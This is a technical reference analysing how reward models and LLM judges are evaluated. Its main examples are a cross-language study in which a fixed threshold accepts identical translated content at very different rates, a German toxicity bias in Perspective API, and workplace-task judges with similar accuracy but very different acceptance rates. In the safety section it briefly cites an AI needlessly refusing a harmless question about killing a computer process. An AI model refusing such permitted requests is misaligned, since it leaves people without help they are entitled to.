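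Across all responses, the correlation between ratings and reference scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both lowered it to 0.27. Using the ratings to choose among each prompt's four responses gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that choosing by reference score would give. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

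The two correlations differ because most of the variation, 74% in the judge's ratings and 81% in the reference scores, is between prompts. When all four answers to a prompt are poor, GPT-5 can correctly rate them low without identifying the least bad one. Given these shares and the two correlations, agreement about the prompts' averages accounts for about 0.41 of the overall 0.47. That agreement is useful for filtering but irrelevant to best-of-N, where b(x) cancels.

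Ties made selection harder. The judge used only about 20 different ratings, and about two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. Landesberg also asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly, using a separate set of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the set included 500 easy pairs that inflate these figures. In a stricter best-of-4 test that took the cost of the comparisons into account, comparing every pair did worse than rating each response separately.

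Landesberg also tested five judges other than GPT-5 on 500 prompts, and each again had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The strongest, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69.4% of the possible gain from selection. Converting each judge's ratings with a single increasing curve improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the gain from selection almost unchanged. This is expected from the algebra, because an increasing curve cannot reverse the order of two responses.

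The percentages depend on the set-up. The reference scores are themselves a proxy for quality. The four responses also came from different models and system prompts, whereas a developer usually draws several samples from one model. Landesberg tested sampling from one model and found a gain of 2.2%, but used only 24 prompts, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained model?

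Even where offsets cancel, pairwise accuracy is an incomplete guide. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each combination, they optimised a language model with the substitute and measured how much of the achievable improvement in true quality the language model gained.

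More accurate reward models generally led to better language models, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Expected calibration error barely correlated with the final result (0.17 and 0.06), so a calibration measure is not necessarily a better test than accuracy. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two predicted the result better. These findings come from a synthetic setting, where a reward model replaces human judgement and PPO runs without a KL penalty.

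Malik and colleagues also find that accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicts best-of-N performance. RLHF performance also depends on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same model family. They cite earlier work showing that the variance of a reward model's scores across responses to the same prompt affects RLHF, and accuracy does not measure that variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that RLHF applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the language model's own responses, so accuracy on a benchmark with different prompts and responses can be misleading.

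The right test therefore depends on the use. For best-of-N, a developer should check whether the reward model picks good responses from several drafts by the model that will be deployed. For RLHF, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, choose test tasks by how well they predict the performance of the trained language model. For a filter, the developer needs to check pointwise calibration, which neither of the other tests measures. A team that uses one reward model both to rank drafts and to block unsafe ones has to test it for both uses.

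## How far do acceptance rates diverge when the content is the same?

When Zhou and colleagues applied one global threshold to translations of the same responses, acceptance rates differed between languages by 20 to 43 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt. These gaps are much too large to be sampling noise. But Zhou and colleagues overstate how accurate their evaluators are. They also scored only the rejected response in each pair, so an offset in scores between languages is not the only possible explanation.

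### How the study worked

The study used 100 items per language from each of the four categories in RewardBench and M-RewardBench, so every reward model scored 9,200 responses across 23 languages. Zhou and colleagues used the rejected responses because their scores vary widely. Scores for good responses tend to cluster near the top of the scale, which makes differences between languages harder to see.

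The four reward models have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Two are Skywork models, one built on LLaMA and one on Gemma. The others are URM, also built on LLaMA, and BTRM, built on Qwen. The four judges are Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, LLaMA 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. M-Prometheus is the only one of the eight evaluators trained specifically for multilingual evaluation.

The judges' 1-to-5 rubric does not define what each number means. Each judge read it in the language of the item, so some differences in ratings may come from how strict the wording sounds in each language. The reward models had no rubric, so this problem does not affect them.

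The researchers set a separate threshold for each evaluator and category, using the median score from a held-out set. If language made no difference, about half of the rejected responses would pass in every language.

### Which languages score higher

The four judges give the same responses an average of 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models' average scores are highest in Greek (+0.54 on a standardised scale) and lowest in English (−0.54). For Skywork-LLaMA, the 92 published averages (23 languages in four categories) have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so one unit on this scale is the spread of those averages, not of individual responses. The standardised scores can therefore rank the languages, but they cannot be used in the earlier formula that converts an offset into an acceptance-rate gap.

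Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. For reward models, the Spearman rank correlation is −0.81, so languages with fewer web pages tend to get higher scores. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well the points fit a straight line, is weaker, at −0.58. The pattern is weaker for the judges.

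"Lower-resource" is a relative term here. In the paper's list of languages, Hindi, Arabic and Persian are classed as high-resource, although all three receive high scores. Indonesian is classed as mid-resource but is among the three lowest-scoring languages for the reward models. None of the 23 languages is classed as low-resource, so the results cannot show how evaluators treat languages with very little training data.

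The languages that score highest also vary by evaluator. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic are in the top quarter for most evaluators, but M-Prometheus, the judge trained for multilingual evaluation, ranks English fourth from the top and Arabic fourth from the bottom. On reasoning, Skywork-Gemma's average score is highest for English. Language averages correlate at 0.59 between URM and Skywork-LLaMA, which share a base model, but some pairs of evaluators have a correlation near zero. A developer therefore cannot assume that offsets measured on one evaluator apply to another.

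Language has a statistically significant effect for all eight evaluators, but within a category it explains only 0.7% to 16.5% of the variance in a reward model's scores. Most of the rest comes from differences between the responses. Even a small language effect can cause a large gap in acceptance rates because it moves many scores in the same direction. With the threshold at the median, many responses are close enough to cross it.

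### How large are the gaps, and how much is noise?

The 43-point gap in the abstract is for harder chat. It comes from a table with one row per category, which appears to average the four reward models, so a single model can have a larger gap. Skywork-LLaMA has a 44-point gap in the safety category between English and Ukrainian alone. On harder chat, language explains 16.5% of the variance in Skywork-LLaMA's scores but at most 4.0% in the other three models' scores. Skywork-LLaMA's gap on harder chat is therefore probably well above 43 points, and the other models' gaps are probably smaller.

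Some gap would appear by chance even if language had no systematic effect. With 100 responses per language, a few languages will happen to have slightly more responses above the threshold, and the gap compares the two most extreme of the 23. The paper does not report the size of this chance gap, or noise floor, so the estimate below is this reference's own calculation.

At a median threshold, each response has a 50% chance of passing, which gives a pass-or-fail result a variance of 0.25. Part of that variance is common to all languages, since a response that scores high in one language usually scores high in the others. This common part moves all the acceptance rates together and does not affect the gap. Zhou and colleagues report that, after subtracting each language's average, 81.2% of the variance in scores is common to all languages. If scores follow bell curves, the corresponding common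 part of the pass-or-fail variance is arcsin(0.812)/(2π) = 0.151. The part specific to one language is therefore:

0.25 − 0.151 = 0.099

For 100 responses, the standard deviation of an acceptance rate from this source is √(0.099/100), or about 3.15 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 23 draws from a bell curve are, on average, 3.86 standard deviations apart, so chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 12 points between the highest and lowest rates.

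The common share ranges from 74.7% to 89.2% across the four reward models, which puts the floor between about 10 and 13 points. The floor also depends on the size of the held-out set. If only 50 items per language remained after the threshold was set, the floor would be about 17 points.

Subtracting 12 from each reported gap would remove too much, because noise and real language effects add in variance rather than in range. The last column of the table subtracts the noise variance instead, assuming that the language effects also follow a bell curve.

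| Category | Reported gap | Estimated gap without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Harder chat | 43.0 points | 41 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 35 points |
| Chat | 33.8 points | 32 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 16 points |

Noise therefore explains little of the gap in the first three categories. It could explain more of the gap in the reasoning category, especially if the held-out set was large.

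### The English and Ukrainian safety scores

Skywork-LLaMA orders 93% of the English safety pairs correctly and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. With about 100 pairs per language, that gap could be chance, so a developer checking only accuracy would have little reason to worry. But at the same threshold, 23% of the rejected responses pass in English and 67% in Ukrainian. If the rejected responses' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the threshold is 0.74 standard deviations above the English average and 0.44 below the Ukrainian one, so the Ukrainian scores average about 1.2 standard deviations higher for the same content.

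One of the prompts is the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The chosen response challenges the premise and the rejected one accepts it. Skywork-LLaMA ranks the chosen response higher in both languages, but the rejected response scores −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, a difference of about 8 points.

Zhou and colleagues write that the threshold filters out the English version and lets the Ukrainian one through. This is hard to reconcile with the same model's median safety scores elsewhere in the paper, which are −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. Hindi is one of the higher-scoring languages in this category, so the median for all languages should be well below −4.51, and both versions should pass. The researchers may have used a different threshold or set of items for the example. The 8-point difference between the two versions' scores does not depend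 on the threshold.

Also, not every accepted response in the safety category contains harmful content. Some prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. For these, the chosen response answers the question and the rejected one is a needless refusal. The 67% acceptance rate for Ukrainian therefore includes some refusals, which are unhelpful but harmless. Measuring how much additional harmful content gets through would require separate acceptance rates for harmful responses and needless refusals.

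The median threshold is also unrealistic for a safety filter, because it lets through half of the responses that labellers rejected. A stricter threshold would probably reduce the gap in percentage points but could increase the ratio between the languages' acceptance rates, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The English and Ukrainian rates already differ by a factor of 2.9.

### An offset or weaker discrimination?

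A bad response can score higher in one language than in another because of an offset, which raises the scores of good and bad responses alike, or because the evaluator is worse at telling the two apart. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer +3 and a bad one −3 in English, but +1.5 and −1.5 in Hindi. The bad answer gains 1.5 points in Hindi, although the average of the two scores is still zero. Zhou and colleagues compared only rejected responses, so we can't tell this compression from an offset in their score differences.

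The accuracy figures suggest that compression may contribute. The reward models give their highest average scores to Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi. These four languages also have the lowest accuracy, from 79.5% for Hebrew to 83.9% for Arabic, when the published accuracies are averaged over the four reward models and the chat and safety categories. English has the lowest scores and the highest accuracy, 93.8%. An offset alone would not produce this pattern, because it leaves accuracy unchanged. Scores also vary most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, which is consistent with compression.

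Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese has both fairly low accuracy and low scores. Scoring the chosen responses too would help distinguish compression from an offset. An offset would raise their scores by about as much as those of the rejected responses, while compression would raise them less or even lower them.

In either case, a filter with a fixed threshold accepts the same content at different rates in different languages. But if compression is part of the cause, pairwise accuracy partly reflects the problem in these models, because weaker discrimination usually lowers accuracy too.

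### How accurate were the evaluators?

The detailed results do not support the abstract's combination of the 43-point gap with pairwise accuracy above 90%. Over chat and safety, average accuracy is 83.0% for Skywork-Gemma, 84.8% for URM, 88.5% for Skywork-LLaMA and 90.9% for BTRM. The judges average between 80.0% and 87.5%, even with ties counted as correct. URM orders only 56% of the Hebrew chat pairs correctly, little better than chance. The 43-point gap comes from the harder chat category, for which the paper reports no accuracy.

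Gureja and colleagues tested two of the same reward models on all of M-RewardBench's general categories, including harder chat and reasoning, and found lower average accuracy, 76.2% for URM and 70.5% for BTRM. On chat, URM was on average 20.8 points less accurate in other languages than in English. A developer who checked URM's accuracy in each language would have seen a problem, but not how high or low its scores were.

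Zhou and colleagues also report a gap of up to 34 points among languages where accuracy is above 95%. This is better evidence that high accuracy can coexist with a large gap, but it comes mostly from one model's scores on easy chat comparisons. Only 22 combinations of reward model, language and category exceed 95%. All 22 are in the chat category, and 19 come from BTRM. No reward model exceeds 93% on safety in any language.

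### Are the translations really equivalent?

The translations that Zhou and colleagues describe as professional human work came from Google Translate. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which of two translated responses they preferred. The speakers agreed with the original labels in 80.0% to 86.7% of cases at first, and in 94.2% to 98.0% after the researchers filtered the items and corrected labels. This is good evidence that translation preserved which response is better, but it does not establish that each response is as good as the English original, which a comparison of absolute scores requires.

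Translation quality affects evaluators. Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with a weaker translation model. They did not test human-written translations.

Translation errors do not easily explain the direction of the results. Machine translation is usually worse for languages with less data, and clumsy text should get lower scores, but these languages got higher ones. However, translation can improve a rejected response by correcting its spelling, softening an insult or dropping a harmful detail, and the response would then deserve a higher score.

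The English responses are also the only originals, so comparisons with English mix the effects of language and translation. Leaving English out reduces the range of the reward models' average scores from 1.08 to 0.92 standardised units, so most of the spread is between translated versions. To measure the effect of translation separately, a researcher could translate the English responses into another language and back, then score them again in English.

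### Do newer judges have the same gaps?

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on safety and harder chat with two later judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. The rating difference in the table is the highest average rating for any language minus the lowest, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Category | Rating difference | Rank correlation with resources | Acceptance-rate gap |
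|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Harder chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Harder chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points |

The paper calls GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B frontier models, meaning among the most capable available, but much stronger models were available by July 2026, when it came out. GPT-4.1-mini is the small version of a 2025 model, and Qwen3-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as two of the original judges. The results do not show whether the stronger models have the same bias.

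The 14-point gap for GPT-4.1-mini is close to the 12-point noise floor. That floor is only a rough guide here, because the calculation assumes continuous scores. A judge that uses whole numbers gives many responses exactly the median rating, so its acceptance rate depends heavily on whether those responses pass. The correlation of −0.71 with the amount of web text in each language is stronger evidence of a real effect, since noise would be unlikely to produce such a strong correlation.

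The order of languages depends on the judge. GPT-4.1-mini gives English, Korean and Japanese the lowest safety ratings, but the original four judges, on average, placed Korean and Japanese among the six highest.

### Evidence from other evaluators

*MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose good web documents for training multilingual language models. The researchers translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and 200 into Spanish. GPT-4o rated each text's educational value separately from 1 to 10, and also chose the more educational text in each pair. The prompts told the model to ignore the language, and the researchers averaged repeated judgements to reduce random variation.

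GPT-4o's pairwise choices were nearly the same across languages. Its ratings of single texts varied more, especially for texts of middling quality (scores between 3 and 6). This fits the claim that absolute scores are less stable across languages than comparisons. But the test used one judge and two target languages, and Chen and colleagues present the results as scatter plots without measuring an acceptance-rate gap. Scatter can also come from differences between individual texts that cancel out on average, rather than from an offset between languages. They attribute the scatter to subtle changes introduced by translation. When they select training documents, they keep the top 10% within each language, so an offset between languages cannot affect how many documents each language contributes.

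The other check concerns Perspective API, Google's toxicity detector, which scores comments from 0 to 1. It was trained on labelled comments, so the argument about Bradley-Terry training does not apply to it. But websites apply fixed thresholds to its scores, and *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that it scores German text as more toxic than the same text in English.

Researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions for toxicity with Perspective API. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085. At a threshold of 0.7, which the API's developers recommended, a platform would remove ten times more of the German tweets than of their translations. Italian tweets and their English translations received almost the same scores.

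Machine translation could have made the English versions milder by dropping slang or swear words. Nogara and colleagues therefore also translated Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher, so softer English translations of German tweets cannot fully explain the difference.

The cause looks different from the one in the 23-language study. German is a high-resource language, and a few exact values account for more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. The difference between the two versions grows with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9, so the bias does not look like a constant offset. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the German score is one of the two numbers in the difference.

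The Perspective API results are therefore an independent example of a fixed threshold producing different results for the same content in different languages, but they do not confirm that lower-resource languages get more lenient scores. They also describe the model as it was in 2022 and 2023. Researchers have little time left to repeat the test, because the service will close after 31 December 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who build their measurements on such services.

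## Why would a model score some languages higher than others?

Reward models order responses less accurately in languages with less training data, yet they tend to give those languages higher scores. Across all the models Gureja and colleagues tested, average accuracy ranges from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese and is generally higher in data-rich languages. LLM judges have a similar weakness. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found that in most low-resource languages, verdicts from Jev, a low-cost judge, match the English verdicts less often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the higher scores come from the model's uncertainty. The two often rise together in their data, but the uncertainty measures are weak and several other causes also fit.

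### The uncertainty hypothesis

The idea is that an evaluator has lower expectations in an unfamiliar language, so the same response earns more points. Zhou and colleagues split each score into four parts:

score(i, ℓ) = f(xᵢ) + β · NLL(i, ℓ) + b(ℓ) + ε(i, ℓ)

Here i is the response and ℓ is its language. The content term f(xᵢ) is the score the response would get if language played no role. NLL measures uncertainty, and β is the number of points added per unit of NLL. The term b(ℓ) is the language's offset that remains after accounting for uncertainty, and ε is noise. If uncertainty explained the whole language effect, β would be positive and b(ℓ) would be the same for every language.

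NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the NLL, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The researchers computed the NLL with the base language model behind each reward model, so it measures how improbable the text is under that base model, not how uncertain the reward model's score is.

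### Does the measure capture more than length?

Zhou and colleagues add up the NLL of all tokens in a response instead of averaging it. They argue that text in an unfamiliar language has a higher total NLL but also more tokens, because the tokenizer cuts it into smaller pieces, so averaging would hide the difference. They take a higher total to mean that the language is harder for the model, since the translations have the same content.

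The table gives their figures for URM. The last column is a rough token count, calculated by dividing the summed NLL by the NLL per token.

| Language | Summed NLL | NLL per token | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 |

Both the summed NLL and the token count are 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, so the summed NLL adds little information here beyond the token count. It also does not distinguish Arabic from Italian, although URM's average score is clearly higher in Arabic.

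The values look wrong. LLaMA 3.1, the base model of URM, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give an NLL of ln(128,000), or 11.8 per token. The reported values are nearly three times that. Even if they are sums over the four categories, the average would be about 8, which is far too high for a capable model on ordinary text. Skywork-Gemma's summed NLL for English is about 559, less than a sixth of URM's for the same responses.

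One possible cause is a loading error. A reward model usually lacks the layer that predicts the next token, and software that loads it as a language model may fill that layer with random weights. Every token would then get a similar, very high NLL. Gemma would be unaffected because it reuses its input layer for prediction. Only the code could confirm this guess. If it is right, the results for the other three models show how scores relate to length, not to uncertainty.

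### How strong is the correlation?

Zhou and colleagues find a rank correlation of +0.81 between a language's NLL and its score when they average over all reward models and categories. The correlation is much lower for individual models.

| Reward model | All categories | Chat | Harder chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM | +0.67 | +0.58 | +0.86 | −0.14 | +0.81 |
| Skywork-LLaMA | +0.52 | +0.58 | +0.55 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
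| Skywork-Gemma | +0.51 | +0.17 | +0.63 | −0.66 | +0.65 |
| URM | +0.35 | +0.12 | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.39 |

The 16 single-category correlations average 0.38. Nine are significantly positive and one, Skywork-Gemma on reasoning, is significantly negative. Pooling the models raises the correlation because it averages out their individual quirks, but a developer deploys a single model, which still has its quirks.

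With 23 languages, even the pooled correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is larger because 15 of the languages are Indo-European, and closely related languages are not independent data points. In the pooled data, NLL also predicts scores no better than each language's share of web pages does (correlation −0.81).

### Measures that do not use token probabilities

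Zhou and colleagues also tried three measures of uncertainty that involve no token probabilities.

| Evaluator | Measure | Correlation across languages | Correlation across responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | Disagreement between attribute scores | +0.73 | +0.92 |
| URM | Predicted variance | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Semantic entropy | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | Semantic entropy | +0.65 | +0.24 |

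URM predicts five attributes of a response and combines them into one score. Disagreement between the attributes is a poor measure of uncertainty because they describe different things. A short, correct answer can get a high score for correctness and a low one for verbosity even when neither score is uncertain. The correlation of +0.92 suggests that the spread between attributes mostly grows with the score.

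URM also predicts a variance for each attribute. According to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), which introduced URM, this variance captures variation in human preferences. The paper uses an ensemble of models to measure uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. Zhou and colleagues did not train an ensemble.

Semantic entropy is more convincing because it uses the judge's own verdicts. The researchers sampled five written judgments of each response, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how evenly the judgments were spread across the groups. But all the responses were rejected ones, and on a 1-to-5 scale a response that deserves a 1 can only be misjudged by rating it too high. Inconsistent judgments would then raise both the entropy and the average rating, even if the judge had no tendency to be generous.

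### Controlling for uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether language still predicts scores after accounting for NLL. For each reward model and category, they fitted three regressions to 2,300 scores, using NLL, language, or both. Adding language to NLL significantly improved the fit in 15 of the 16 cases, all except URM on safety.

The effect sizes are more informative than the significance tests. On average, language explains 4.4% of the variance in scores by itself and adds 4.6% to a regression that already includes NLL. If uncertainty explained the language effect, controlling for it should have reduced language's contribution, but the contribution shrank in eight cases and grew in seven.

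This is evidence against summed NLL as the explanation, but weaker evidence against uncertainty in general. The regressions leave out the content term f(xᵢ), so β also reflects differences between responses, especially their length. The language terms absorb everything that is constant within a language, including the model's average uncertainty about it. A regression with a separate term for each of the 100 responses would compare translations of the same text, and the existing data is enough to run it.

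The researchers also fitted a separate regression within each language. If harder text always scored higher, every slope would be positive. The table gives the slope counts across 23 languages and four reward models.

| Category | Significantly positive | Significantly negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4 | 23 | 65 |
| Harder chat | 23 | 42 | 27 |
| Reasoning | 73 | 0 | 19 |
| Safety | 43 | 1 | 48 |

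The relationship between NLL and score within languages is sometimes the reverse of the one between them. On harder chat, URM gives lower scores to high-NLL responses within each of the 23 languages, yet languages with a higher average NLL get higher scores. Skywork-Gemma does the opposite on reasoning. The difficulty of individual responses therefore can't explain the shift between languages. A simple bonus for length can't explain it either, because within a language a response's summed NLL depends heavily on its length.

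### Do scores drift towards the middle?

A rival explanation is compression, in which an evaluator gives middling scores rather than high ones when it is unsure. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human-translated reading exercises in 122 languages. The good response was a coherent exercise with a passage, a question and answer choices, and the bad one mixed parts of different exercises. In languages with less training data, bad responses scored higher and good ones scored lower. This happened with GPT-4, the judge Prometheus 2 and Skywork-LLaMA, which is also one of the four reward models in the 23-language study.

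For the open models, the score gap between good and bad responses, averaged across languages, was at most about 60% of the gap in the language where it was widest. The written feedback from Prometheus 2 shows how this can happen. The model gave a coherent exercise 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with feedback that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a scrambled exercise 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, with feedback that the passage supported the question well.

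Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected responses, so compression may largely explain why some languages score higher than others. It doesn't explain the low scores in Chinese, which fit the NLL hypothesis better because Chinese text has a low summed NLL in three of the four models. The low Chinese scores would also fit an effect of token count.

Other research on judges has found the opposite bias. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. The paper also cites four 2025 studies in which judges gave lower ratings to text in low-resource languages.

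Their test of familiarity resembles the one above but uses perplexity, which is based on the average NLL per token. When the judge M-Prometheus compared English answers with Chinese ones, less familiar answers were somewhat less likely to win, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. Language again mattered after controlling for familiarity, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. The two studies differ too much to contradict each other directly, since one compares short exam answers across languages and the other scores single responses. But LLM evaluators do not always give lower-resource languages higher scores.

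### Other possible causes

Script is one possible cause. The reward models' average standardised score is 0.13 for the ten languages in non-Latin scripts and −0.10 for the 13 in Latin script. But Romanian scores well above English, though both use Latin script, and Chinese and Japanese score low despite their non-Latin scripts. Rewriting Hindi responses in Latin letters would test the effect of script while keeping the words the same. Splitting English text into smaller tokens would similarly test the effect of token count.

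Translation style could also affect scores, because every version except the English one is a machine translation. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that LLM judges have a stronger bias related to translated text in low-resource languages such as Amharic and Hausa than in French. If reward models give higher scores to text that reads like a translation, the increase could be largest in languages with little data. Comparing translations with responses originally written in each language, matched for quality by human raters, would separate the effect of translation style from the effect of the language itself.

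The language of the rubric may also affect judges' scores. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found in exploratory checks on health questions that translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of Spanish responses. Translated rubrics may therefore explain part of the judges' shift in the 23-language study, but not the reward models' shift.

The remaining possible explanation is scarce preference data in languages other than English. Developers train reward models mainly on English comparisons, which train the models to give bad English answers low scores. If this training transfers only partly to Hindi, bad Hindi answers will get higher scores than equally bad English ones. This would explain why English has both the lowest average score and the widest spread.

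A retraining experiment could test this. A researcher would translate one set of preference pairs into all the languages, then train three reward models from the same base model, one on English pairs only, one on equal shares of every language, and one on mostly Hindi pairs. If preference data sets the pattern, bad Hindi answers should score lowest in the Hindi-heavy model. If the pattern comes from the base model's pretraining text, the order of languages should be much the same in all three. Each model would need several training runs with different random seeds. If the order changed from run to run, that would suggest the offsets are accidents of training, which is possible because the loss does not determine their level.

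For the same reason, balanced data might not remove the offsets. Pairs that compare responses across languages would supply the missing information about each language's score level. If adding these pairs removed the offsets, that would show that training can correct them, but not why the model favoured Hindi over English.

The researcher could also use the repeated runs to measure uncertainty better, by how much the models disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that the scores of models in an ensemble can differ by a constant that the loss ignores, which makes the models look uncertain even when they agree on every comparison. The researcher should therefore measure how much the models disagree about the score difference between two responses to the same prompt, where the constant cancels, and check whether languages with more disagreement also have higher scores.

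## Does the same failure appear outside language?

Researchers have found parts of the same failure in workplace tasks, academic fields, images and arithmetic, but none of these studies shows the whole pattern. That would require groups of equally good content with different acceptance rates at one cut-off, despite high pairwise accuracy within each group. The most detailed evidence comes from workplace tasks, where LLM judges with almost the same pairwise accuracy accept very different shares of responses, though those judges were not very accurate.

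### Workplace tasks

Lyu and Thompson took their worker ratings from an existing survey. People in the United States read AI responses to tasks from an occupation they had experience in and rated how a manager would view each response. They used the nine-point scale described earlier, where 7 or higher means acceptable without edits. The comparison with LLM judges uses 4,501 of these ratings from 307 occupations, with about five responses per task.

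The 33 judge configurations use models from six families, including Claude, GPT and Qwen. Many are the same model with a different prompt, so they are not 33 independent tests. Some prompts are pointwise, meaning the judge sees one response at a time, and others are listwise, meaning it rates all the responses to a task together.

Workers accept 61.1% of the responses. The judges accept between 3.0% and 97.9%, with a median of 43.9%. Every judge configuration's average rating differs significantly from the workers' average, with 29 too low and four too high. The table shows some of the configurations, along with two simple statistical predictors that Lyu and Thompson fitted to a separate set of worker ratings.

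| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Average rating minus workers' average | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, pointwise | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, pointwise | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, listwise with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, pointwise | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, pointwise | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
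| Regression on word frequencies | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| The same average rating for every response | 0.500 | −0.05 | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the pointwise Qwen judge order pairs almost equally well, but their average ratings are 4.4 points apart. A company using Claude Opus would conclude that AI can do almost none of this work unaided, while one using the Qwen judge would conclude that AI can do most of it. Across the 32 configurations with nearly complete data, the correlation between pairwise accuracy and bias in the average rating is only −0.22.

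The biases are stable. On a separate set of tasks and workers, GPT-5.4-mini's average was 2.49 points too low, compared with 2.50 in the main test.

### A correct average with the wrong acceptance rate

GPT-OSS-120B's average rating is almost right, but it accepts far more responses than the workers do. Lyu and Thompson attribute this to compression, since the standard deviation of its ratings is only 0.83 times the workers'.

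The narrower spread explains only part of the gap. If ratings followed a bell curve and a whole-number rating of 7 or more corresponded to a value above 6.5, the workers' average of 6.97 and standard deviation of 1.94 would give an acceptance rate of about 60%, close to the actual 61.1%. GPT-OSS-120B's average of 7.09 and standard deviation of 1.61 would give about 64%, far below its actual 78.4%. Most of the gap must therefore come from the shape of the distribution, with many ratings at or just above the cut-off.

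The predictor in the last row of the table is an extreme case. It gives every response the average rating from the training data, 6.92, so it has almost no bias. But it accepts nothing, because 6.92 is below 7.

### Better ordering, worse averages

Showing a judge all the responses to a task together usually helps it rank them. Lyu and Thompson raised the fine-tuned Qwen judge's pairwise accuracy from 0.596 to 0.658 by switching from pointwise prompts to listwise prompts with worked examples. But the judge became worse at identifying the tasks and occupations where AI responses were better overall. The correlation between its average ratings and the workers' fell from 0.215 to 0.096 across tasks and from 0.254 to 0.087 across occupations.

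The result met numerical criteria that the researchers had set in advance, on separate tasks and workers. A likely explanation is that the judge used the scale mainly to rank responses within each task. The between-task share of variance in its ratings fell from 37.8% to 18.1%, so a rating of 7 carried less information about how a response compared in quality with responses to other tasks.

This happened only in the fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model. They had been fine-tuned on pointwise prompts, so the listwise format was also new to them. The same switch improved ordering in four models without this fine-tuning and had no clear effect on their task or occupation averages. The result suggests that ordering can improve while scores become less comparable between prompts, but it does not establish that listwise prompts generally have this effect.

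### Limits of the workplace evidence

These are LLM judges rating on a scale defined in words, not reward models trained on comparisons, so their errors can't come from the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. They show that a judge can rank items as workers do but still score them too high or too low, because it applies the wording of the scale differently.

Pairwise accuracy was also low. The best configuration reached 0.658, and a regression on word frequencies alone reached 0.643. These figures would already have made a developer doubt the judges, so this is not a case of high accuracy hiding a problem.

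Each response has only one worker rating, so some of the disagreement comes from differences between workers. This noise makes it harder for any judge to reach a high pairwise accuracy, but it can't explain the differences in acceptance rates. If half the variance in the workers' ratings were noise, the bell-curve estimate above for the share of acceptable responses would rise from 60% to about 63%, which is still far from 3.0% or 89.8%.

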